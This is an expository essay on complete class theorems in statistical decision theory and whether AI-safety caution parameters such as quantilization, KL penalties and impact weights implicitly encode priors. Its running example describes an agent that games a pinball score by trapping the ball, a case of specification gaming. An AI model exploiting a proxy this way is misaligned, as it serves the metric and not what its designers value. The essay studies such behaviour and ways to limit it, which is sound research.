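# Complete class theorems and whether every conservatism dial is a hidden prior

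## What is a conservatism dial, and what would it mean for one to be a prior?

A conservatism dial is a number in an artificial agent's objective that sets how much task performance the agent gives up for the sake of caution. AI safety researchers have proposed several such numbers, and in each case somebody has to pick the value. Complete class theorems, results in mathematical statistics dating from the 1940s, show that under certain conditions, any way of deciding that has no strictly better alternative is also the best way for someone who holds a particular prior. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world before any data come in. A designer who picks a level of caution may therefore have also picked a belief about the world without noticing, which is what "hidden prior" refers to.

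In the Atari game Video Pinball, a player can keep scoring indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, supposed that the designer wants a high score without this trick. The in-game score is then a proxy utility, U, which the agent can compute but which may overstate what the designer values. Carey also had recordings of 380 games by human players. An agent that maximised the score learned the trick. An agent that imitates the recordings stays close to what people do, but it is not trained to play better than they do. A quantilizer lies between the two. It ranks the human games by score and imitates only the top fraction q of them. At q = 1 it imitates all the games, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser.

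The designer cannot work out what q should be from the score or the recordings. Carey tried fractions from a half down to a hundredth on three tasks, and on all three the quantilizers did better than the maximiser by the designer's own standard. However, no single fraction was best on every task. On a task with a simulated hopping robot, q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while larger fractions hardly improved on it. On pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, with no clear trend in q.

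### The decision problem

A simplified pinball problem, with invented numbers, shows how statisticians usually lay out a choice like this. There are two possible states of the world. In one, the score is sound, meaning the designer is happy with points however the agent earns them. In the other, the score is flawed, because the designer regards trapping the ball as cheating. The agent can either trap the ball or play normally. A loss function gives a number for how bad each action is in each state. Playing normally when the score is sound wastes an opportunity, for a loss of 2. Trapping the ball when the score is flawed has a loss of 10. The other two combinations have a loss of 0.

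Before acting, the agent receives an observation. A reviewer watches a clip of the trick and either objects or stays silent. The reviewer objects 80% of the time if the score is flawed and 20% of the time if it is sound. A decision rule is a function from observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions; in machine learning the usual word is policy. Its risk function lists its expected loss state by state. With two observations and two actions there are four rules that involve no randomness:

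| Decision rule | Expected loss if the score is sound | Expected loss if the score is flawed | Average loss if the chance of a flaw is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trap | 0 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Never trap | 2 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Trap unless the reviewer objects | 0.4 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Trap only if the reviewer objects | 1.6 | 8 | 2.88 |

The table shows that the last rule is perverse, since trapping unless the reviewer objects has a lower expected loss in both states. One rule dominates another when it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. This is a weak requirement. Always trapping meets it simply because no other rule does as well when the score is sound.

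The last column needs a prior, so suppose the designer gives the flawed state a probability of 0.2. The updated probability, called the posterior, is 0.5 after an objection and 1/17, or about 0.06, after silence. Trapping has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a flaw is below 1/6, so the best plan is to trap after silence and play normally after an objection. A rule that minimises average loss under a prior is called a Bayes rule for that prior. *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, points out that the term is confusing because it sounds like Bayes' theorem, the formula that produces the posterior.

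Now let p, the prior probability of a flaw, vary. The Bayes rule is to always trap when p is below 1/21, to heed the reviewer when p is between 1/21 and 4/9, and to never trap when p is above 4/9. The perverse rule is not a Bayes rule for any p. The other three rules, together with random mixtures of neighbouring ones, form a complete class, meaning that every rule outside the class is dominated by one inside it. The University of Bath's *Statistical Decision Theory* gives the general result that, with finitely many states and observations, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.

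A designer can also guard against the worst state without naming a prior. The minimax rule minimises the largest expected loss across states (in terms of utility, it is the maximin rule). Here it plays normally after an objection and, after silence, traps with probability 5/9. Its expected loss is 10/9, about 1.11, in either state. The same rule is a Bayes rule for p = 4/9, the least favourable prior, under which the best rule's expected loss is highest. So the designer has built an agent that behaves like one that assigns a 44% probability to a flaw, despite never specifying a probability.

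Most of this vocabulary goes back to Abraham Wald, a mathematician who moved from Vienna to the United States in 1938. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) traces the risk function, the minimax principle and the least favourable prior to his 1939 paper. In 1945 he connected this work to John von Neumann's theory of games by treating Nature as an opponent who chooses the state. Erich Lehmann introduced the concept of a complete class, and Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) proved that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. Wald's book on the whole theory appeared in 1950, the year he died. The dials are much more recent. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and she was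 not working on statistical estimation. Her worry, as MIRI's *New paper* summarises it, was an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and does so without regard for whether it causes a market crash.

### Four dials

The base distribution γ is a reference distribution over actions, such as the distribution of human pinball games, on which people trust the proxy on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(x‖y) measures how much a distribution x differs from a distribution y. It is the average under x of log(x/y), and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

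- Quantile fraction q: π(a) = γ(a)/q for actions a in the top fraction q of γ as ranked by U, and π(a) = 0 for the rest. The agent samples from the best-scoring part of what the base distribution would have produced.
- KL strength τ: choose π to maximise E_π[U] − τ·KL(π‖π₀). The agent pays τ for each unit by which its policy π departs from a reference policy π₀.
- Pessimism parameter θ: value an action at V = min_b { E_b[u] + θ·KL(b‖b₀) }. An imagined adversary replaces the agent's belief b₀ with a gloomier belief b, and pays θ for each unit of distortion.
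- Impact weight λ: choose a to maximise U(a) − λ·R(a). The agent pays λ for each unit of R, a measure of how much it changes the world around it.

Raising q, τ or λ makes the agent more cautious, but raising θ makes it less cautious. When θ is small, the penalty on distortion is small, so the adversary can distort a lot. As θ goes to infinity, the agent approaches an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, as *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes.

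Taylor showed that the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of sampling from γ, or at most ten times for q = 0.1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the best policy for a given τ, which is π ∝ π₀·exp(U/τ). If one output scores τ points more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other under π are e (about 2.7) times what they were under π₀.

Because this formula looks like Bayesian updating, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls the reference policy a prior. The paper is about language models, and its prior is a distribution over texts the model might write. A prior in Wald's sense is a distribution over states of the world, such as whether the score is sound, and this is the kind a dial might hide.

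The impact weight addresses a different worry, that a powerful enough system could meet a harmless-sounding goal, like filtering the spam in one account, by shutting down the internet. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) subtract a penalty for making the world differ from one in which nobody had switched the system on. The impact weight multiplies this penalty. They call it a scaling factor and leave its value open. *Low impact agency* (2023) observes that the agent does nothing if the weight is too high and may have a large unintended impact if it is too low.

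### One phrase, three claims

Calling a dial a hidden prior can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The mathematical claim is only that the agent with the dial behaves as a Bayes rule for some prior would. In the pinball example without the reviewer, a designer who names no prior counts the trapping trick as worth 2 points more than normal play and subtracts a penalty λ for using it, so the agent gains 2 − λ. A designer who assigns prior probability p to a flaw computes an expected gain of 2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p. The two gains are equal when p = λ/12, so a penalty of 3 has the same effect as a 25% belief in a flaw.

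The translation has limits even here. A charge of 15 would need p = 1.25, which is not a probability, so the number on the dial no longer converts into a belief. An agent with p = 0.5 would still behave the same way, because it never traps either. A dial can also make an agent cautious in a way that no prior would. In an example from *Complete Class*, one action is worth 2 in each of two worlds, while two others are worth 1 and 10, and 10 and 1. A dial could steer an agent to the steady 2, but no prior over the worlds favours that action, and tossing a coin between the other two gives an expected 5.5 in both worlds.

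The stronger, interpretive claim is that the dial's setting represents what the designer believes. Wald did not read his own theorem this way. He wrote in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) that in many statistical problems the existence of a prior "cannot be postulated", and that where one exists the experimenter usually does not know it. He studied Bayes rules mainly because they enter into his results on complete classes. He also wrote, of the game against Nature, that one can hardly say Nature wants to hurt the experimenter, though it may not be unreasonable to behave as if it did.

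Setting a dial in practice doesn't look much like stating a belief either. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tuned the penalty's scale by grid search, separately for each penalty and each test environment, and kept the value with the best average performance. That works in a test environment because the experimenters have written down the true performance measure, which the agent lacks. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) compared agents trained at several penalty weights on 100 levels, each played ten times. The penalty almost always lowered performance, and no weight was clearly right.

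Even a designer who has a belief in mind may set the dial by more than that belief. A charge of 3 corresponds to p = 0.25 if the trick loses 10 when the score is flawed, but to p = 0.5 if it loses 4, so nobody can read the belief off the dial without knowing the losses. The pessimism parameter θ need not be read as a belief at all. The adversary's minimum equals −θ·log E[exp(−u/θ)], with the expectation under the original belief b₀, an identity that Hashidate (2026) uses throughout *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*. Take a bet that pays 0 or 10 at even odds. At θ = 5 the agent values it at about 2.8 instead of 5. One can say that the agent faces an adversary who has raised the chance of the bad outcome from 50% to 88%, subject to a penalty for changing the odds. One can also say that the agent's odds never moved and that it dislikes the spread between 0 and 10,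 which is a risk attitude rather than a belief about the world.

A further claim is normative, that a dial which hides a prior is defective. This has some force, because people can dispute a stated belief and revise it in light of evidence, while a bare λ = 3 gives them little to argue with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects to quantilization on similar grounds, asking where the trusted distribution, the estimate of its error and the acceptable level of risk are supposed to come from. It adds that turning the dial will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without much warning.

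But Armstrong and Levinstein see legibility as an advantage of their formula, because the goal can stay simple and a human reader can easily see that low impact is intended. And if Wald was right that people often have no prior to write down, demanding one may only lead them to invent it. If a designer sets λ = 3 because she thinks one score in four is flawed and that the damage would be 10, her dial reflects her belief quite accurately. Even if we accept the interpretive claim, whether she should have written down the 25% and the 10 instead is a question about good practice, which can't be settled by a complete class theorem.

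## What do complete class theorems prove, and where do they stop?

Under the simplest complete class theorem, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states, observations and actions, like the pinball problem with a reviewer. The proof is short and mostly geometric, and it shows where the hidden prior comes from.

### From a line to a prior

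Each pinball rule has two expected losses, so we can plot it as a point, with the loss if the score is sound on the horizontal axis and the loss if it is flawed on the vertical axis. Always trapping the ball is at (0, 10), and trapping unless the reviewer objects is at (0.4, 2). With k states, each point has k coordinates, which form the rule's risk vector. *Complete Class* (Abram Demski) and *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) each give a version of the following argument.

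1. An agent can toss a weighted coin to decide which rule to follow. Its expected loss in each state is then the weighted average of the two rules' losses, so its point lies on the straight line between theirs. The set S of all achievable points is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its members. In the pinball problem, S is a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners.
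2. Take an admissible rule with risk vector r. Let Q be the set of points, achievable or not, that would improve on r, with no coordinate higher and at least one lower. Q is convex too. Because no rule dominates this one, Q and S have no point in common.
3. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat boundary between two convex sets that do not overlap (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). So there are numbers a₁, …, aₖ, not all zero, and a constant c such that a₁s₁ + … + aₖsₖ ≥ c for every s in S, while the same sum is at most c for every point in Q. The point r belongs to S and has points of Q arbitrarily close to it, so its own sum is exactly c.
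4. None of the numbers aⱼ is negative. If one were, a point of Q with an enormously lower loss in state j would push the sum above c.
5. Divide each aⱼ by their total. The results πⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1, so they have the form of a prior. Under this prior r has the lowest average loss of any achievable point, which makes the rule a Bayes rule.

The numbers aⱼ form the boundary's normal vector, the direction at right angles to it, so the prior describes how the boundary tilts. In the pinball drawing, a prior probability p of a flaw corresponds to a line with slope −(1 − p)/p. A line through the corner (0.4, 2) touches the parallelogram without cutting into it if its slope is between −20 and −1.25, which corresponds to p between 1/21 and 4/9. Heeding the reviewer is therefore compatible with a wide range of beliefs. The minimax rule from the previous section lies partway along an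 edge, where only the line along that edge touches the parallelogram without cutting into it, so the rule is compatible only with p = 4/9.

The five steps don't require the weights to be probabilities. Demski points out that if the coordinates are the losses of k people instead of the losses in k states, the same argument gives each person a weight, which is very close to a theorem of John Harsanyi's about utilitarianism. Suppose one person cares only about pinball points and another regards the trick as cheating. A weight of 0.25 on the second person's losses would represent how much her preferences count, but it would lead to the same behaviour as believing there is a 25% chance of a flaw. So even where the theorem applies, anyone who extracts a weight from a dial still has to argue that it is a weight on states of the world.

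### Priors that rule a state out

The converse needs an extra condition. A Bayes rule is admissible if its prior has full support, meaning that the prior gives every state a positive probability. A rule that dominated the Bayes rule would do better in at least one state and no worse in the others, so it would have a lower average loss under that prior. This is impossible because the Bayes rule minimizes that average loss.

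This can fail when the prior lacks full support. Suppose the pinball agent can also refuse to play, for a loss of 3 if the score is sound and 0 if it is flawed. Never trapping dominates refusing, since it loses only 2 if the score is sound and also loses 0 if it is flawed. But for a designer who is certain the score is flawed, the two are tied for best. So a needlessly cautious agent can still be optimal under some prior, although in this case that prior must put all its weight on the flawed state.

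An admissible rule need not be a Bayes rule for any prior with full support. Demski's 2018 post originally stated that it must be, and a commenter, jessicata, gave a counterexample. An agent announces a probability x that a coin will land heads. Its loss is (1 − x)² if the coin lands heads and x² if it lands tails. Always announcing 0 is admissible, because any other announcement does worse if the coin lands tails. But an agent that assigns heads probability h minimises its expected loss by announcing h. If h is 0.01, announcing 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.0099 and announcing 0 has an expected loss of 0.01. So announcing 0 is optimal only if the agent assigns heads probability 0, and such a prior does not have full support.

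Demski conceded the point and edited the post. The separating hyperplane can run parallel to an axis, in which case one weight is zero. He suspected that his original statement might still hold with finitely many actions, and it does. If the agent can only announce whole percentages, announcing 0 is optimal for any h up to 0.005, and every such belief except h = 0 leaves heads possible. The achievable set now has corners and flat sides instead of a smooth curve, and the separating line at a corner can be tilted so that both states get positive weight. An agent that never takes some action may therefore have ruled out a state, or it may just lack finer options.

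### Caution that no prior supports

The earlier example had a safe action worth 2 in each of two worlds and two risky actions worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). These are utilities, so higher is now better. If p is the probability of the first world, the risky actions have expected utilities of 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p. These add up to 11 for every p, so at least one of them is always 5.5 or more. No prior therefore makes the safe action the best choice, and a coin flip between the risky actions dominates it.

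If the safe action is worth s in both worlds, it is optimal when s is at least as large as both expected utilities, so p must lie between (10 − s)/9 and (s − 1)/9.

| Worth of the safe action in each world | Does the coin flip dominate it? | Beliefs in the first world that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | None |
| 5 | Yes | None |
| 5.5 | No, they tie | Exactly 1/2 |
| 6 | No | 4/9 to 5/9 |
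| 8 | No | 2/9 to 7/9 |
| 9.5 | No | 1/18 to 17/18 |

It is easy to build a dial that lands in the top row. Suppose an agent averages each action's utility over the two worlds and subtracts λ times the gap between them. The risky actions score 5.5 − 9λ and the safe one scores 2, so once λ is above about 0.39 the agent takes the safe action. No belief about the two worlds justifies this choice. (This takes the numbers at face value, so that 10 is worth exactly five times as much as 2. An agent with curved utility is a different case, and belongs with risk attitudes.)

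When the safe action is worth 6, the agent's caution is consistent with a prior, but an observer learns only that the agent acts as if the first world had a probability between 44% and 56%. At 9.5, nearly any belief would lead to the same choice, so the observer learns almost nothing. Some caution therefore corresponds to no belief at all, and much of the rest narrows the belief only to a range. The observer can infer a single exact belief in special cases, such as the tie at 5.5 or the coin forecaster who can choose from a continuous range of announcements.

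### Infinitely many states

A designer is often unsure about a quantity that could take any value in a range, such as the size of a proxy's error. The number of states is then infinite, so the finite theorem does not apply.

The result still holds for some infinite sets of states. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove it when the states form a compact set, which for points in ordinary space means a closed and bounded one. They also require every rule's risk to vary continuously with the state, and the set of achievable risk functions to include its own lower boundary. The proof has the same structure as before, with functions in place of vectors, and the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem turns the separating hyperplane into a prior. Having infinitely many states is not the main obstacle for many practical dials. An agent with finitely many actions and observations meets these conditions if its uncertainty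 is about the proxy's error on each action and the designer can bound every error, say between −100 and 100.

Without a bound, an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule for any prior. Suppose a quantity can take any real value, an agent sees a measurement X of it with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and the agent's loss is the squared error of its estimate. Reporting X is admissible, with an expected loss of 1 whatever the true value is. But Duanmu and Roy (2016) note in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that this rule is not a Bayes rule for any prior. An agent whose prior is a normal distribution around 0 with variance K would shrink its estimate to KX/(K + 1), which is 0.99X when K = 99, and its average loss would be K/(K + 1), which is always below 1.

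As K grows, the shrunken estimate approaches X, so reporting X is a limit of Bayes rules. Wald and later statisticians proved that under some conditions every admissible rule is such a limit. But a limit of Bayes rules can be inadmissible. Charles Stein showed that this happens when an agent estimates three or more unknown means at once and reports each measurement unchanged. The James–Stein estimator, which shrinks all the measurements towards zero by a common factor, has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true means are. With ten means that are all zero, the expected error falls from 10 to 2. The James–Stein estimator is also inadmissible.

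The use of limits can also fail in infinite dimensions. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that, with finitely many states and a closed, bounded set of achievable risks, every admissible rule is a limit of rules that are optimal for priors with full support. For instance, the forecast of 0 is the limit of the forecasts 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2025), in *ABB theorems*, constructed a convex set in an infinite-dimensional space for which the result fails. One of its undominated points is isolated from all the others, and no strictly positive weighting supports it.

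Another repair is to allow improper priors, whose total weight over the states is infinite. With a uniform weight over the whole number line, the usual formula for the posterior gives X itself as the best estimate. Under stricter conditions than those for limits, every admissible rule is optimal for some proper or improper prior. But a uniform weight over the whole line is hard to see as anybody's belief, because it treats any finite range as negligible compared with what lies outside it.

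Duanmu and Roy kept total probability at 1 and changed the number system. They used nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic that adds infinitely large numbers and infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. A normal prior with an infinitely large variance K is then legitimate, and reporting X comes within an infinitesimal of the best average loss. In *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) went on to prove that a rule is admissible exactly when it is optimal, among ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state a positive but possibly infinitesimal weight. The theorem requires the set of available rules to be convex, but it doesn't require compactness or continuity.

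This also shows that a coin forecaster who announces 0 need not have ruled out heads. If the forecaster gives heads an infinitesimal probability ε, the expected loss from announcing x is x² − 2εx + ε. For any ordinary x above zero, x² is larger than 2εx, so announcing 0 is the best ordinary forecast.

Infinitesimal probabilities make the hidden prior even harder to interpret as a belief, because no ordinary bet or amount of ordinary evidence could distinguish a designer who assigns a possibility probability ε from one who assigns it 2ε. Duanmu and colleagues also give a version without infinitesimals for problems with bounded risk, but its priors are only finitely additive. Such a prior can assign each whole number a probability of 0 and still assign the set of all whole numbers a probability of 1.

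### When the data cannot settle the matter

The theorem is most useful when admissibility excludes some decision rules. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2026), Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye describe a large class of problems in which all decision rules are admissible.

In their main example, a policy maker decides whether to introduce a policy in a country where nobody has tried it. She has noisy estimates of its effect in other countries, and she assumes that the effects in two countries differ by at most a constant C times the distance between them, which measures how different the countries are. In one calibration, C is 2.5 and the two nearest countries are 7.5 and 7.9 units away. Even if she knew that the true effect in both was exactly 10, the effect at home could be anywhere from −8.75 to 28.75. More data from the same countries would remove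 the noise but not narrow this range. Economists call an effect like this partially identified.

The theorem is that every decision rule is admissible if the data leave the sign of the effect open in this way over some range of possible findings. A rival rule that dominated hers would have to adopt the policy at least as often as hers when the effect at home is positive, and no more often when it is negative. But for any set of true effects in the countries with data that falls in this range, the effect at home could have either sign, and the data would have the same distribution either way. The rival must therefore adopt the policy exactly as often as her rule does for every such set. With normally distributed noise, that is possible only if the two rules are practically the same.

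That last step depends on the noise. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, where a high enough reading proves that the effect is positive. A rule that always tosses a coin is then dominated by one that acts on such readings and tosses a coin otherwise. By contrast, suppose the data do reveal the effect, and the policy maker has a single normally distributed estimate of the effect at home. Any rule other than adopting the policy when the estimate is above some cutoff is then inadmissible.

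The pinball problem gives the same result if nobody knows how the reviewer's objections relate to flaws. Suppose the reviewer objects to either 20% or 80% of clips, and the score may be sound or flawed at either rate, which makes four states. To dominate a given rule, another rule would have to trap the ball exactly as often at both objection rates. But a rule consists only of its chance of trapping after an objection and its chance after silence, and the trapping frequencies at the two rates determine both chances. The other rule would therefore be the same rule, so every rule is admissible, even the perverse one of trapping only when the reviewer objects.

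The finite theorem still holds here, so the perverse rule must have a prior. One such prior assigns 60% probability to a sound score with a reviewer who objects often, and 40% to a flawed score with a reviewer who rarely objects. An objection then lowers the probability of a flaw to 1/7, which is below the 1/6 threshold for trapping, and silence raises it to 8/11. In a problem like this, a designer learns nothing about whether a dial is good by showing that it has a prior, because every possible behaviour has one.

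A proxy's error on unfamiliar actions is probably often such a case. If nobody in the recordings trapped the ball, more recordings like them cannot show whether a designer would object to trapping it. Suppose the designer is willing to assume that the proxy overstates true utility by at most 0.5 on average under the base distribution. For an action with a probability of one in a thousand under that distribution, the overstatement could still be as large as 500. If the proxy rates that action 20 points above normal play, the designer cannot tell whether it is better or worse. The assumption sets no limit on the error for an action that never occurs in the base distribution.

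The theorem covers a choice between two policies with normally distributed data, so it does not apply directly to an agent with thousands of possible actions. But its argument only requires that the same observations be compatible with either answer, and that they be rich enough that two different rules cannot agree on average. With extra knowledge, a problem may no longer meet these conditions. Examples are having a reviewer with known error rates on unfamiliar actions, as in the original pinball problem, or having a good reason to think that the error grows slowly as behaviour becomes less familiar. Partial identification also doesn't justify every cautious action. The safe action worth (2, 2) does worse than a coin flip in both worlds, so uncertainty about which world is real cannot justify it.

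Other criteria narrow the choice, but not always usefully. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in their country example a maximin policy maker keeps the status quo regardless of the data. The policy maker could instead minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action in each state, but infinitely many rules do this in the calibration above. If the estimate from the nearest country is 19, one of these rules is to adopt the policy for certain, and another is to adopt it with a probability of about 91%. In the altered pinball problem, where the losses already measure regret, the minimax rule is to disregard the reviewer and trap with probability 1/6. Its worst expected loss is about 1.67, up from 1.11 when the reviewer's error rates were known.

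The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a less formal version of this worry in *On expected utility, part 4* (2022). He imagines someone at a desk who stabs a pencil into their own eye. If one of the possible worlds contains gods who reward this, any plan that makes the stabbing less likely does worse in that world, so the stabbing is admissible. With enough strange worlds on the list, almost any act is admissible. How much the theorem excludes therefore depends on which states the designer lists, and the designer has to choose them before assigning a prior.

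### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof also assumes that the agent can randomise freely. Suppose the safe action in the payoff table is worth 5 and coin tosses are not allowed. Neither risky action dominates the safe one, since each is worth only 1 in one of the worlds, yet no prior makes the safe action optimal. Software can generate random numbers easily, but people may have good reasons not to use them. Montiel Olea and colleagues mention the inconvenience of random policies and the unfairness of treating people in the same population differently. A designer who forbids coin tosses for such reasons can end up with an agent whose policy is cautious and undominated but is not a Bayes rule for any prior.

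A related assumption is that only the expected loss within each state matters. The coin flip in the payoff table gives either 1 or 10, and 5.5 is the average. Carlsmith notes that the theorem starts from agents who already maximise expected utility over coin flips, and extends this to uncertainty about which world they are in. He doubts that anyone can easily remove the assumption, because the convexity of S depends on it.

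Demski has a partial defence. He argues that the description of the world can include measurement error, so that a world where the thermometer is right and one where it is wrong are two different worlds. The theorem then needs no probabilities for observations. The description can also include coin tosses, with separate sub-worlds for heads and tails. An agent whose attitude to coins violates the usual axioms could then do better in some sub-worlds without doing worse in any. Demski offers this only as a sketch, and it appears to assume that the agent judges each sub-world on its own, which someone who dislikes the spread in outcomes between heads and tails doesn't do.

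The loss function also has to be fixed in advance. If trapping the ball under a flawed score loses 10, heeding the pinball reviewer corresponds to believing that the probability of a flaw is between about 5% and 44%. If the same mistake loses 100, the range is about 0.5% to 7.4%. The agent behaves identically in both cases, so a prior inferred from its behaviour is only as trustworthy as the losses used to calculate it.

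Elliott Thornley raises a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI safety researchers have often cited the complete class theorem as one of several "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a dominated strategy. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. The complete class theorem begins with a numerical loss for every outcome, so it already assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's counterexample, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. This person's preferences are incomplete, because if they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg.

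A critic replied in the comments that summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions, and that people had questioned this one before. The two of them ended up agreeing that an agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser if it has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, and that the theorem gives no reason why an agent's preferences should be complete.

An agent that maximises U − λR has complete preferences because the formula gives every action a number. The designer's own preferences may still have gaps. If she cannot say how many pinball points a side effect is worth, choosing λ forces her to set an exchange rate she didn't have before. The theorem then turns that rate into a prior, even though the gap was in her judgement about value.

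A designer can satisfy every assumption and still ignore her own beliefs. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a farmer wants apples and doesn't care about carrots. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples. On a weird farm, planting apples yields only carrots, and planting carrots yields five apples. Suppose the farmer is 99% sure that the farm is normal but plants carrots anyway. Her expected harvest is 0.05 apples, compared with 9.9 if she had planted apples. Yet planting carrots is admissible, because nothing else does as well on the weird farm. It is optimal only under priors that give the weird farm a probability of at least two thirds, so anyone who inferred her belief from her behaviour would conclude that she thought the weird farm more likely than not, even though she gave it a probability of 1%.

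## Which prior makes a quantilizer optimal?

Jessica Taylor justified quantilizers without mentioning a prior. She assumed only that sampling from the base distribution γ does little harm on average, and proved a limit on how much more harm sampling from its top fraction q can do. A prior appears when we recast the argument as a game in which an adversary chooses where the proxy is wrong. The adversary's best move corresponds to a simple belief about the proxy, but this belief doesn't explain why the agent should sample at random.

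### Taylor's theorems

Taylor supposes that an unknown cost function c gives every action a hidden cost, zero or more, for harm that the proxy leaves out. Her first theorem limits the quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times that of γ. It holds for any c, because the quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as γ does. With the 380 pinball recordings and q = 0.1, the quantilizer imitates one of the best 38 games, so each of these has a probability of 1/38 instead of 1/380. If all the hidden cost is in one of them, the expected cost rises tenfold, the largest increase possible under any c.

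Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same 1/q limit for every cost function has a higher expected proxy score. MIRI therefore describes quantilization as optimal among strategies that are low-cost in this sense. To see why, suppose a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as γ does. It would then break the limit for a cost function that is positive only for that action. So a strategy that respects the limit must give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. The q-quantilizer scores highest under these ceilings because it gives the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

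Both theorems take q as given. To choose q, a designer has to know how large the hidden cost might be, and for this she needs the cost budget k.

### Choosing q against an adversary

In the game, the agent picks a policy π. An adversary then picks a cost function, knowing π but not which action the agent will draw from it. The costs must be nonnegative and average at most k under γ. The agent's payoff is its expected proxy score minus its expected cost, E_π[U − c].

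The adversary does best by putting its whole budget on the action a with the largest ratio π(a)/γ(a). A cost of k/γ(a) on that action uses up the budget, and the agent's expected cost is then π(a)·k/γ(a), which is k times the ratio. If the agent accepts a largest ratio of 1/q, its worst expected cost is k/q, and by Taylor's second theorem the q-quantilizer gets the highest score under that limit. So the agent's best reply is always some quantilizer, and only q remains to be chosen.

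Let u(s) be the proxy score at the top fraction s of γ. Then u(0) is the best score, u(0.1) is the score that 10% of the base distribution beats, and u(1) is the worst score. A q-quantilizer guarantees a payoff of

G(q) = (1/q)·(∫₀^q u(s) ds − k).

A larger q lowers the average score but also lowers the worst expected cost. Setting the derivative of G to zero gives the condition for the best q:

∫₀^q (u(s) − u(q)) ds = k.

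The left side is the total amount by which the chosen actions beat the cutoff score u(q), weighted by how common they are under γ. Rearranging the condition gives ∫₀^q u(s) ds = k + q·u(q). Substituting this into G leaves u(q), so the agent's guaranteed payoff is the proxy score at its cutoff.

Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 under γ, so that u(s) = 100(1 − s). The left side of the condition is then 50q², and the best q is the square root of k/50.

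| Cost budget k | Best q | Mean proxy score | Worst expected cost | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1% | 99.5 | 0.5 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 20% | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 12.5 | 50% | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

At a budget of 50, the agent imitates γ. At larger budgets, the condition has no solution. Imitation is still the best policy, but its guarantee is negative. At a budget of 60 the guarantee is −10, so an agent that could do nothing, for a payoff of 0, would be better off doing nothing.

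A maximiser does very badly in this game. If γ is uniform over 1,000 actions, an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can put a cost of 500 on the top action, leaving the maximiser with about −400. If γ is continuous, each individual action has probability zero, so the maximiser's loss has no limit. Many published methods maximise a weighted sum of imitation and reward, and Carey points out that they have the same problem whenever they settle on one action.

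There are exceptions when γ has few actions. Suppose the best action has a probability of 20% under γ and scores 10 points more than the next best. With a budget of 1, the adversary can subtract at most 5 points from its score. Always taking that action is then the right choice, because it still beats the next best by at least 5 points.

Imitation is best whenever the budget is at least the mean score minus the lowest score, which is 50 − 0 = 50 in the example. If half the base actions score 51 and half score 49, a budget of 1 is enough. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* argues informally that an agent facing a flat proxy has nothing to gain by departing from γ, and that quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions clearly outperform imitation.

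### The belief on the other side of the game

To find the prior, let the adversary move first. Call the cutoff score t, and let the adversary choose the cost

c*(a) = max(U(a) − t, 0).

The hidden cost c* is zero for actions that score t or less and equals the excess over t for all others. Its average under γ is the left side of the condition for q, so it equals the budget. With k = 0.5, for example, the cutoff t is 90 and the top 10% of actions exceed it by 5 on average, so the average cost over all actions is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

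An agent facing c* receives min(U, t), the proxy score capped at t, so it cannot get more than t. The quantilizer guarantees t even when the adversary moves second, so neither side can improve on its choice, and t is the value of the game. A budget of 0.5 is equivalent to a cap of 90, and a budget of 2 to a cap of 80.

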